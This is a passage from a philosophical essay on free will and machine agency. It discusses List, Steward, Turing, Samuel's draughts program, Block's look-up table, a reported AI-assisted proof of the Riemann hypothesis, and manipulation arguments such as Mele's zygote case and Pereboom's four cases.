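This concession complicates List's own restaurant example. By his definition, he can order wine only if at least one exact state that fits his psychological description leads to his ordering it. If his dislike of alcohol is so settled that every such state leads to a soft drink, then he could not have ordered wine, and Luther may have been in the same position at Worms. List would reply that what a person can do is different from what he has reason to do. *Two intuitions about free will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2014)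 argues that someone can have several options while endorsing only the one he takes. On this view, Luther could have recanted, but not wholeheartedly.

That distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that the rejected option was possible in the sense defined by the toy example. An economist counts wine as an option because it is on the menu and List can afford it. Whether any exact state of his brain would have led him to choose it is a separate question, which would remain open even if he chose a soft drink a thousand times in a row. So List can deal with determinism in the brain more easily than with a person who always does what their reasons favour. Dennett avoids this problem because he doesn't require Luther to have had an alternative.

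### Whether the openness is only ignorance

The most common objection to List is that the woman's options look open only because we don't know whether she is in a1 or a2. Anyone who knew that would also know what she was going to drink.

List replies that this confuses a claim about A with a claim about a1. "A can be followed by B or by C" is about A, and it would remain true even for someone who knew every exact state in the universe. Pointing out that a1 leads only to tea repeats what he already accepts about the lower level. He adds that there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato showed in 2015 that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. This reply is weaker, since our world may well have a lowest level.

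List is right that the openness of A is not ignorance. But the critic can accept this and still ask why it matters, since the woman was in a1 as well as A, and a1 led to tea. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, agrees with List that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, but takes this to mean that the world could unfold in more than one way given its actual past and laws. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, find List's model formally consistent but think it falls short philosophically.

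Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, also grants that the model works but objects to what List does with it. Imagine that you live in London and are deciding on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester. You have the money and the time, but you stay at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body were always going to be in London on Saturday. If your atoms could not have been in Manchester, neither could your body, and you can't go anywhere without your body, so you could not have gone.

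List can say that "could" changes its meaning halfway through this argument, from what physics allows to what is possible for an agent. Wright therefore offers a simpler case to show that facts about atoms limit what we say about larger things. A deterministic machine fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green one if it hits the edge. A coarse description of the machine leaves both lights possible. But suppose a detector measures one atom in flight and shows that it will go through. Wright thinks nobody would then say the green light could still come on.

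List can agree about that moment. The detector's reading is a large-scale fact that anyone in the room can see, so a coarse description of the machine should now include it, and only the red light is possible given that description. But the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose that a scanner in the next room displays "a1" just before the woman goes to the cupboard. If the description of her surroundings includes the display, she can't make coffee, though she could have without the scanner. An instrument she knows nothing about has removed one of her options, which is strange. List might reply that a psychological description needn't include a display she never sees. But the display is a visible fact that would settle what she does, so he needs some reason for leaving it out besides the fact that it would settle her choice.

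Wright also argues that List's evidence is of the wrong kind. An anthropologist may need to mention people's belief in gods to explain a ritual, but this doesn't justify the ritual. Similarly, economists may need to mention options to explain what people do, but this doesn't show that people have the sort of options that would justify blaming them. Wright reports List's reply, which is that responsibility belongs to the level of agents, so we should judge its requirements at that level. That is reasonable, but incompatibilists believe that one of the requirements is about the past and the laws of nature, and List hasn't shown that they are wrong.

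Step 2 of the argument from regularity moves from "it always does the same" to "it could not do anything else", where "could" has at least two meanings. If a sceptic means that the exact state of a machine's circuits allows only one outcome, that may be equally true of people.

But the levels argument alone does little to show that a machine is an agent. Wright's slit has two open outcomes at the coarse level but doesn't choose between them, and the same is true of almost any gadget whose inner details we leave out. Agents differ from such gadgets mainly in meeting List's other two conditions.

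### The chess computer and the thermostat

A simple chess program seems to meet those conditions. It considers the legal moves, scores each one by how well it serves a goal and plays the best. List thinks it would be a mistake to say it has free will, because we can explain it just as well without mentioning choice, as a system that takes each board position to one fixed next position. The same applies to a thermostat, which we could describe as "choosing" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold. In his view, we should credit a system with free will only if we can explain it better by describing it as making choices than in any other way. For people, such descriptions are often indispensable. List would say the same of an AI system so complex that other explanations were impractical, and he mentions language models as possible candidates.

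List's verdict on the thermostat is convincing, but the chess computer is less clear. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so nobody could write out the rule that takes each one to the next. In practice we would have to state it as "play the move with the highest score", which brings back the goal and the options. List acknowledges in a footnote that one might argue this. Since Orseau and colleagues used much the same reasoning to count a Go program as an agent, his test may let in more machines than he intends. It also makes free will depend partly on what explanations people can manage, though a machine doesn't change when someone finds a simpler explanation of it.

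*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology, argues that List's conditions are necessary for free will but not sufficient. They think he has described only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue a fixed goal flexibly without anyone's help, which a self-driving car already has. Strong free will would also require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. In their view, this takes conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because a system that feels nothing cannot care about its values. Moral responsibility, the third level, also requires sensitivity to norms.

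The distinction between pursuing goals and revising them is useful. A man who gives up a well-paid career because he has come to think it worthless does something no route planner does, and List does not mention this in his three conditions. The claim that revising goals requires feelings is less well supported. The critics rely partly on experiments in which people credited robots with free will only if they thought the robots were conscious or had such feelings. The experiments show what people associate with free will, which may not be what free will requires. The critics also say that List rejects emergence and so cannot accept that values cause anything, but he describes free will as an emergent phenomenon and makes causation by mental states one of his conditions.

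Their practical worry is that a company whose product causes harm could say "the system decided, not us". List doesn't hold that free will is enough for moral responsibility, so his view gives the company no excuse. Even if the system did decide, the company might still be responsible for having built and sold it, since more than one party can be responsible for the same behaviour.

### Does agency need an open future?

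Helen Steward argues that a deterministic world would contain no agents at all, not even animals such as cats, and so nobody to blame. Compatibilists usually ask whether it is fair to blame people in such a world. She thinks this concedes too much, because it assumes that agents could exist there.

She argues that an agent has a two-way power, to do something or not to do it, and uses it to *settle* what happens to its body. However strong someone's desires and however firm her decision, she still has to act. But nobody can settle what is already settled, so if the distant past and the laws of nature fixed every movement of a cat's paws, the cat settles nothing, and its movements are merely events that take place in it.

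In its favour, this view matches a distinction that people draw very early. Steward cites research in developmental psychology suggesting that even young infants treat animals, but not other objects, as sources of their own movement. She thinks we most likely think this way because the difference is real. The view also makes sense of weakness of will, since we can easily imagine someone who has every reason to get up but stays in bed.

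Steward thinks that agents can be predictable. If her children were trapped in a burning house, she might be unable to stop herself from running in, and anyone who knew her could predict it. She would still be acting, because she could use the front door or the back, and search upstairs or downstairs first. A bored cat that sees a mouse may have to stalk it, but it can take different routes and pounce at different moments. Steward requires only that some detail of how the agent moves be open. A man who orders the same drink every night for forty years meets this condition if he could have lifted the glass a moment later. So although Steward believes that determinism would abolish agency, her view doesn't support the claim that something which behaves regularly is not an agent.

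She does deny that computers are agents. When a computer opens a program, she says, changes in some of its parts explain the changes in others, and the computer as a whole adds nothing. She thinks an animal as a whole can affect its parts. To type a paragraph, for example, a person has to coordinate memory, balance, eyesight and eight fingers, and it would be an enormous coincidence if these separate processes happened to fit together. But a computer also coordinates many components, and its design and operating system explain why this is no coincidence, so the need for coordination doesn't show that anything is undetermined.

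List agrees with Steward that agency requires some indeterminism, but he looks for it at the level of psychology, where it is consistent with determinism in physics. Steward thinks agency requires more than one physically possible future. She admits that physicists might prove determinism, and says she would then have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. This is sensible, since it would be absurd to conclude that nobody had ever done anything. But it suggests that we are more certain that there are agents than that agents need an open future.

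In *Causality and Determination* (1971), Elizabeth Anscombe held that human freedom requires physical indeterminism, though indeterminism is not enough for it. She suggested more tentatively that the intentional behaviour of animals we would not call free may also require it. Mayr (2022), in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, examines three lines of argument for the suggestion about intentional behaviour and rejects them all.

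Anscombe herself raises one difficulty. If the particles in a cat's body determine everything that happens, the cat's seeing the mouse seems to play no part in causing the pounce. Mayr replies that determinism requires only that earlier physical states fix later ones, not that they do so by a particular route. They may do so by first producing a higher-level state, such as the cat's seeing the mouse, which then causes the pounce.

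Mayr argues against Steward's view with the example of a bank clerk who faces threats so terrible that he cannot help opening the safe. The threats make it inevitable that the safe will open only by making it inevitable that the clerk will open it. If the robbers had known the code and started the lock themselves, the safe would have opened whatever the clerk did, and he would have been a bystander. Mayr concludes that earlier causes make an agent redundant only when they bypass the agent.

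Steward could answer that the clerk still had some freedom in how he turned the dial, so his action wasn't determined in every detail. That is true, but Mayr's distinction doesn't depend on that freedom. Even if the threats had fixed the exact movement of each finger, the safe would have stayed shut without the clerk.

The last argument concerns intentions and deliberation. A cat stalking a bird will change course if the bird moves, and this can be true even if the cat's behaviour is fully determined. Deliberation would be pointless if the outcome were the same whatever we thought, but not if our thinking is what determines it. Mayr mentions computers that work out how to cut energy costs. They respond to the fact that insulation saves heat, though we take them to be fully determined. He leaves open whether a determined being could reflect on its ends and adopt new ones because it judged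 them good. That is close to the ability that List's critics in Tehran require for strong free will. Animals apparently lack this ability and still act intentionally, so it can't be a requirement for agency in general.

### The lamp that does the opposite

Some people would test this more directly, by telling someone what she is about to do and seeing whether she does it. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person set on defying predictions can make herself unpredictable to anyone who has to tell her the prediction. If a friend says, "You'll have the soup," she can order the salad. It may seem that only a free agent could do this.

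A lamp can also be wired to make any displayed prediction of its behaviour wrong. Suppose a sensor reads a screen on which someone has to display either "on" or "off" as a prediction of what the lamp will do. A simple circuit turns the lamp off if the screen shows "on", and on if it shows "off". Every displayed prediction will be wrong, even if the predictor knows every atom in the lamp. Yet the lamp is completely deterministic and does the same thing whenever the screen shows the same word. Someone who can see the screen and keeps her own prediction private will be right every time. She can even announce that the lamp will do the opposite of whatever the screen shows, and the announcement will be true.

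The predictor fails because any answer it displays will be wrong. If a dimmer replaced the switch and set the lamp's brightness to 100 per cent minus the number on the screen, there would be a correct answer. A prediction of 70 would produce a brightness of 30, but a prediction of 50 would come true.

Defeating a prediction doesn't require agency, and fulfilling one doesn't show a lack of it. If a friend tells a woman that she will order the soup and she orders the salad, she may be showing off, or she may have remembered that she dislikes soup. She will probably order the soup anyway if it is the only thing she can eat. Luther would presumably still have refused to recant at Worms if someone had handed him a note predicting that he would refuse.

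## The draughts program and the look-up table: does a machine do only what was put into it?

A machine that chose as predictably as Hume's gaoler might still owe all its choices to the people who built it. People usually cite Ada Lovelace for the view that machines contribute nothing of their own. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. The last of her *Notes by the Translator*, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, warns readers not to exaggerate what the engine could do. She writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

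To "know how to order" something can mean being able to ask for it, as a man who can't cook can order an omelette in a café. In a stricter sense, it means being able to dictate every step, as a chef could to someone who had never held a pan. Lovelace probably meant the stricter sense, since users of the Analytical Engine would have had to set out its operations on punched cards. If she was right, whenever a machine achieves something, somebody already knew the method.

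### Turing's replies to Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had seen no evidence of a machine that could learn, but that such a machine might still be possible. He adds that if any digital computer could learn, the Analytical Engine could have imitated it, given enough speed and storage.

Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asks how anyone can be certain that his own original work did not grow from what his teachers taught him. Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answers that machines surprise him very often, largely because he works out what to expect in a hurry and gets it wrong.

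That last answer is weak, since a man who forgets that he has set an alarm clock will be surprised when it rings, and the clock deserves no credit. Turing's better answer is that it takes work to find out what follows from a set of rules. A person can know the rules of draughts without knowing the best first move, and a machine that works out such consequences may produce something that nobody had before. Turing thinks philosophers and mathematicians tend to overlook this because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

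Turing also discusses the argument from "informality of behaviour". No set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. A driver knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both come on together. According to the argument, a person who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines. The conclusion doesn't follow, just as Rex's not being a spaniel doesn't show that he isn't a dog.

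Turing suspects that people miss the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as "Stop at red", is something a person can know about and follow. A law of behaviour, such as "If you pinch him he will squeak", applies to a person's body even if the person doesn't know the law. People may obey a complete set of laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

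The remark that a computer only follows instructions involves the same confusion. A computer's instructions are more like laws of behaviour than like the rules a clerk follows from a book. For example, a draughts program may contain no rule about when to sacrifice a piece, even though its instructions determine every move it makes.

Turing did not think observers could ever establish that people obey no laws of behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a new number. Failing to find the rule behind some behaviour is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one. But like a seeded random-number generator, the program was unpredictable only to people who did not know its rule. A program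 that learns is a harder case, because its later behaviour depends on numbers its maker never wrote down.

### What Samuel put into his draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned draughts, or checkers, partly by playing against itself. According to Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its author.

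The program chooses a move by looking ahead. It works through its legal moves, the possible replies, its answers to those replies and so on, usually for at least three moves and sometimes for as many as twenty. It scores the positions at the end of these lines and picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program.

The program scores a position by multiplying a number for each feature, such as how freely the pieces can move, by a weight and adding up the results. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the number of pieces. The program used 16 of them at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. Samuel did not supply the weights, or even specify whether a particular feature was good or bad.

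The program set the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead after each side had moved. For example, mobility might add 4 to the first score and control of the centre take away 1, for a total of 3. If the later score is 8, the first was probably too low, which suggests that mobility deserves more weight and the centre less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with such corrections and based the weights on that record. If a feature usually disagreed with them, the program reversed its sign. It eventually moved the feature with the weakest record back into reserve.

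With this method alone, the program could settle on a score that only counted the squares on the board. That score would always agree with later scores, because the number of squares never changes, but it would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel prevented this by fixing one feature himself. Having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good, and the program could not change this. He notes that if he had reversed the sign of that feature, the program would have got better and better at giving its pieces away.

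Samuel trained the program by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's when Alpha did well enough. In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later had it again with the opposite sign. Samuel then changed the procedure to make the learning steadier. In the next series, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6. The program played the middle game well but tended to open weakly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

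| Part of the program | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The rules, the method of looking ahead and the method of learning | Samuel |
| The aim of having more pieces | Samuel |
| The list of 38 other features | Samuel, who found some of them more or less by accident |
| Which 16 features to use | The program's games |
| Whether each feature is good or bad, and how much it matters | The program's games |

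Samuel also considered having the program invent features of its own, but he knew of no satisfactory way to do it.

### Wiener, Samuel and the genie

Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 paper on purpose and feedback, thought that such programs disproved the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepts that a draughts program can consider only a fixed list of factors. But he says that its tactics, and even the weights it gives those factors, show originality, and that its maker no longer has fully effective control over it.

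He worried mainly about speed. He thought people might eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps only after it has finished its task. If an owner programs a factory to make as many bottles as possible, he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

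Samuel's program fits this description quite well. He chose the aim of having more pieces, and by reversing one sign he could have directed the same learning towards the opposite aim. If the program came to favour mobility, it did so because his rules led it to link mobility to his aim. But Samuel had not worked out that link himself. If he had known the right weights, he could have typed them in and avoided several hours of machine time. Similarly, a client who tells her accountant to reduce her tax bill has supplied the aim, but she hasn't necessarily thought of the scheme the accountant devises.

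Samuel and Wiener were therefore partly addressing different questions. Samuel was concerned with whose aim the machine served, and Wiener with whether its maker could foresee and control what it did, so both could be right about the draughts program. But Wiener's point about control doesn't show that the program originated anything, since a lorry whose brakes fail on a hill also escapes its driver's control.

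Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Compatibilists would reject that choice, since they think a person's will can be real even if her brain is a mechanism. To show that people have wills and his program does not, Samuel would have to point to some difference other than mechanism. One candidate is the ability to revise one's own goals, which the program lacked.

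Samuel held the same view in 1981. In draft comments from that year, he quoted an earlier paper in which Wiener himself had said that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will. Samuel thought this was still true, although computers had become far more complex since then.

### A table of conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an imaginary machine that fits Samuel's remark much better than Samuel's own program does. A judge tests the machine by exchanging typed sentences with it for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks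 one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up.

If the programmers have done their job, the machine will reply sensibly to anything. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the list.

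The example shows that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. The judge would see the same replies from Aunt Bertha, who would have to understand the judge's remarks, and from the machine, which only matches strings of letters. The calculation that separates agents from devices uses only a record of behaviour, so it would give the same result for both.

The regularity of a machine's answers doesn't show whether it understands them. Block also describes a version of the machine that stores a single reply for each point in a conversation, so it would always answer the same remarks in the same way. The version that picks replies at random would vary its answers, but it wouldn't understand any more than the single-reply version.

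The machine would lack intelligence even if it had no programmers, because of the way it produces its replies. Block mentions that the stored conversations logically could come into existence by themselves. If a freak accident had left exactly the right pattern on a blank tape, the machine would make the same puns without being intelligent, and there would be nobody to credit with them. In the original case, the puns are the programmers' because the programmers put them on the tape.

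Block denies that every designed machine is like this one. If people ever build an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by giving it ways to learn and solve problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

A machine can look up an answer that it worked out itself. Another version of Samuel's draughts program stored positions from earlier games, along with scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score already took account of three further moves, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Its tape eventually held more than 53,000 positions. The program looked up their scores much as Block's machine looks up its replies, but no programmer had worked out the scores.

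Block's machine is also far too big to build. He assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if the machine stored only one reply to each remark, the judge's 50 remarks could still come in 10^750 sequences.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That is a good answer about the definition, but size still matters when we judge real machines. If a machine small enough to fit in a building gave sensible replies to whatever anyone typed for an hour, it could not be retrieving whole conversations that people had written in advance. Block warns that a smaller table combined with some tricks might still do as well as most people, because people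 get bored and misread things.

The table might not qualify for Turing's test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the test for machines that had learned to pass it, not machines engineered to pass it. Turing thought that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its maker had planned would be a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Excluding Block's machine on these grounds means accepting his main point, because a judge who applied the rule would need to know how the machine came to give its replies.

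### Surprise as a test of originality

If Samuel could not foresee the weights his program would settle on, perhaps we can recognise a machine's contribution when its maker cannot explain it. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, propose such a test of originality. Roughly, a machine passes if it produces something and its designer cannot explain how. The test requires some regularity, because the machine must be able to repeat the process and a fluke caused by faulty hardware doesn't count.

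It makes sense to ask a machine's designer, not its audience, whether it did only what was put into it. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) describes how Babbage would demonstrate a program that counted 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then departed from the pattern. The change may have astonished his audience, but Babbage had arranged it, and he used it to explain miracles as changes that God had written into the program of nature.

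An audience's surprise also tends to wear off. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) discusses a 1962 article in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum observed that people feel slightly fooled once they understand how a program works, and then dismiss its behaviour as "merely mechanical". A few years later, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA would still fail the Lovelace test, because Weizenbaum knew how it produced its replies.

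But the designer's ignorance is not a good test either, because it depends on the designer as well as on the machine. The same machine could pass on Monday and fail on Friday because its designer spent the week studying its records. By this test, careless designers would tend to produce more creative machines than careful ones. An old payroll system might print amounts that nobody in the firm could explain, and we would call it broken or badly documented rather than creative.

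It is also unclear what counts as accounting for a result. Samuel could explain in general how his program arrived at its weights, and with enough patience could have retraced the calculation of any one. Almost no digital machine will pass if that is an adequate account, but passing would be much easier if he also had to predict the weights or explain why they suited draughts. R&D World reports a related complaint from the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thinks the test lacks clear or measurable parameters. In his own version, the evaluator sets constraints that the machine's work has to meet.

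Explaining how something came about doesn't necessarily take credit away from its originator. If a biographer discovered exactly how a composer arrived at a melody, the melody would still be the composer's.

It is more useful to ask where a result was first worked out. A programmer worked out the pun in Block's machine, whereas the draughts program arrived at its weights by playing. But a new result doesn't by itself show that a machine has done more than was put into it. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but people already had a method that was certain to produce the answer, so Lovelace's remark is true of the calculator even in the strict sense. According to an article in the art magazine Studio International (1974), although the program determines everything a computer does, the machine is still what does it. That is true, but it is equally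 true of the calculator.

### A proof that nobody knew how to order

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much better example of a result that people did not put into a machine. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been unproven since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, his company's AI model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

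Anyone could have ordered this proof by asking for it, but nobody knew how to order it in Lovelace's stricter sense, which requires knowing the steps. Claude's designers knew how to train a model, but they could not have dictated the argument, and mathematicians had been looking for one for more than 160 years.

Mathematicians did have a method that was bound to find the proof eventually. A computer can generate every possible text, starting with the shortest, and check each one until it comes to a valid proof. But even the shorter version that Michael Rubinstein checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was 76,000 lines long, and there are far more possible texts of a single page than atoms in the observable universe. Like Block's table, the method works only if size is no obstacle. Finding the proof in practice meant selecting promising lines of argument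 from far too many possibilities to check one by one, and no designer had made that selection beforehand.

Claude did not do all of this alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People had also written the mathematics from which Claude learned. If this means that the proof was already in what people had put in, and that Claude only drew it out, then no mathematician has ever originated a theorem. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, as Turing pointed out, and every theorem follows from axioms that somebody laid down earlier.

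Samuel's point about aims is harder to dismiss. People wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude existed, and he could say that any smaller goals Claude pursued while working on it derived from theirs. But the same could be true of a research student whose supervisor gave her the problem, and if she proved it, we would not conclude that the supervisor had found the proof.

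## The person made to order: does being designed make an action someone else's?

A supervisor can give a research student her problem without having made the student, but sometimes whoever supplies the aim also supplies the mind that pursues it. Chrysippus, the Stoic who told the story of the hound at the crossroads, faced a similar problem because he held that fate, an unbroken chain of causes, governs everything. His critics objected that punishing criminals would then be unjust, since fate drives them to their crimes.

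Chrysippus's answer survives in *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany by Aulus Gellius that John Rolfe translated in 1927. If you roll a cylindrical stone down a steep slope, you start it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its own shape. A cube given the same push might slide a few inches and stop. Similarly, Chrysippus thought events set people in motion, but each person's will and character determine what they do next.

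Cicero reports in *De Fato* (trans. H. Rackham, 1942) that Chrysippus distinguished "perfect and principal" causes from "auxiliary and proximate" ones. The sight of an unguarded purse stamps an image on a man's mind, which is a proximate cause, like the push that starts a cylinder rolling. Whether he assents to the thought of taking the purse depends on him, as the rolling depends on the cylinder. Cicero thought that Chrysippus wanted to free the mind from necessity but ended up supporting necessity against his will.

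But the stone did not choose its shape. According to Gellius, Chrysippus said that nature makes some minds well from the beginning, while others are rough and ignorant, and that fate makes it inevitable that people with bad characters do wrong. The Stoics also believed that nature was a rational god, so on their view someone did make people's characters. If a mason cuts a stone into a cylinder because he wants it to roll into his neighbour's wall, it still rolls because of its shape, but the neighbour will hold the mason responsible.

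### A goddess with a thirty-year plan

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a man who was designed as an embryo to bring about a particular event. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants the event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of the universe and its laws, so she can work out that an embryo with one particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings it about. She assembles the embryo and leaves the rest to the laws of nature.

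The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and unusually self-controlled. Nobody coerces him. At thirty he deliberates carefully, judges that a certain act is best, and does it. Mele leaves the act open, but we can suppose that Ernie steals a painting. The zygote argument, named after the fertilised egg, goes like this:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
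2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal one does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele doesn't endorse the argument, but it keeps him from endorsing compatibilism. The first premise relies on people finding it obvious that Ernie is not responsible, and many don't. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the argument.

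John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist about responsibility, weakens the premise in *Zygote Argument Remixed* by replacing the goddess Diana with a couple, John and Mary. Fischer thinks that even if they conceived Ernie intending him to do this act thirty years later, their intention does not affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for it. Real parents could not know that their plan would work, so some of our unease about Diana may come from her certainty. But Ernie would be the same man if John and Mary had known exactly what he would do.

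Kristin Mickelson argues that the original argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, because Ernie's trouble may be that he did not create himself, which has nothing to do with deterministic laws. An ordinary person in a deterministic universe didn't create herself either, so both premises could be true. But a person whose zygote formed by chance in an undetermined universe also didn't create herself. If self-creation is the requirement, nobody meets it, so it can't distinguish people from the things they design.

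### Four ways to make Professor Plum a murderer

Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion in smaller steps. He tells four stories, revised several times since 1995, in which Professor Plum kills White for his own advantage. According to a summary on the website of IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, the process behind Plum's decision meets the conditions of the various compatibilist theories in each story. For example, Plum wants to kill White, has no irresistible compulsion, and can take moral reasons into account.

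| Story | What makes Plum reason selfishly | When it acts on him | What its makers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Neuroscientists with a radio link to his brain | While he is deciding, or just before | That he should kill White |
| Programming | Neuroscientists who set up his brain | At the start of his life | That he should kill White |
| Strict upbringing | His family and community | In childhood, before he could resist | That he should usually put himself first |
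| Ordinary determinism | The past and the laws of nature | All his life | It had no makers |

We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Under remote control, Plum is not morally responsible for killing White.
2. No difference between one story and the next is relevant to responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible under ordinary determinism.
4. If determinism is true, we are all in the same position as that Plum.
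5. So if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for what they do.

A reader might suspect that the argument relies on the same trick as the heap paradox, in which removing one grain of sand at a time never seems to destroy the heap. Pereboom replies that one explanation covers all four stories: causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

If Pereboom is right, responsibility for the killing does not pass from Plum to the neuroscientists. They are no more responsible than he is if causes beyond their control determined their decisions too. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* says that Pereboom also considers libertarian theories, in which people themselves start new chains of causes. He thinks such a power might give us the control we need, but that it doesn't fit our best physics, and he concludes that nobody has free will of this kind.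 So his argument can't be used to shift responsibility from a machine to its programmers, because it would excuse the programmers as well.

### When the outside control never stops

Compatibilists can answer Pereboom by finding a relevant difference between the stories, which philosophers call a soft-line reply. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, takes this approach. (She is the same philosopher as Mickelson.)

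The remote control is an obvious reason the action might not be Plum's. In one version, the neuroscientists produce every one of his mental states from moment to moment. His belief that White is rich doesn't lead him to think of killing her, because the neuroscientists supply both the belief and the thought. Similarly, a cartoon might show a man swinging a hammer and then a broken vase, but the first drawing doesn't cause the second, because the artist drew both.

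In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff concludes that a directly manipulated Plum exercises no intentional agency, because his movement is caused through other people's agency in the wrong way. Davidson's climber, whose alarm loosened his grip on the rope, is a similar case.

Pereboom later changed the story so that the neuroscientists press a button just once, before Plum starts to reason, which makes him more selfish than he would have been. Plum does the rest himself. This version is harder to dismiss, because hunger or a bad night's sleep can also make people more selfish without their choosing it.

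The two versions differ in what would happen if the situation changed. Suppose that, a minute after the button is pressed, White mentions that she has left all her money to charity. The Plum who reasons for himself would see that he no longer had anything to gain and would probably give up the plan. The Plum under constant control would give it up only if the neuroscientists no longer wanted White dead, because his behaviour depends on their reasons rather than his own. This is a relevant difference between constant control and programming, so step 2 fails if the argument starts from constant control. It is much less clear that step 2 fails if the argument starts from a single press of a button.

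### Responding to reasons and taking responsibility

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza try to give a general account of what makes a decision process someone's own. They consider the mechanism that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or a drug-induced craving, and hold that a person is responsible if that mechanism belongs to him and responds well enough to reasons.

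To respond well enough, he must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. A thief who would be put off by a year in prison but not by ten would fail. He must also be able to act on such reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza require only that he would do so in at least one possible situation. Someone who steals on most days but would stop if a policeman stood next to him can pass.

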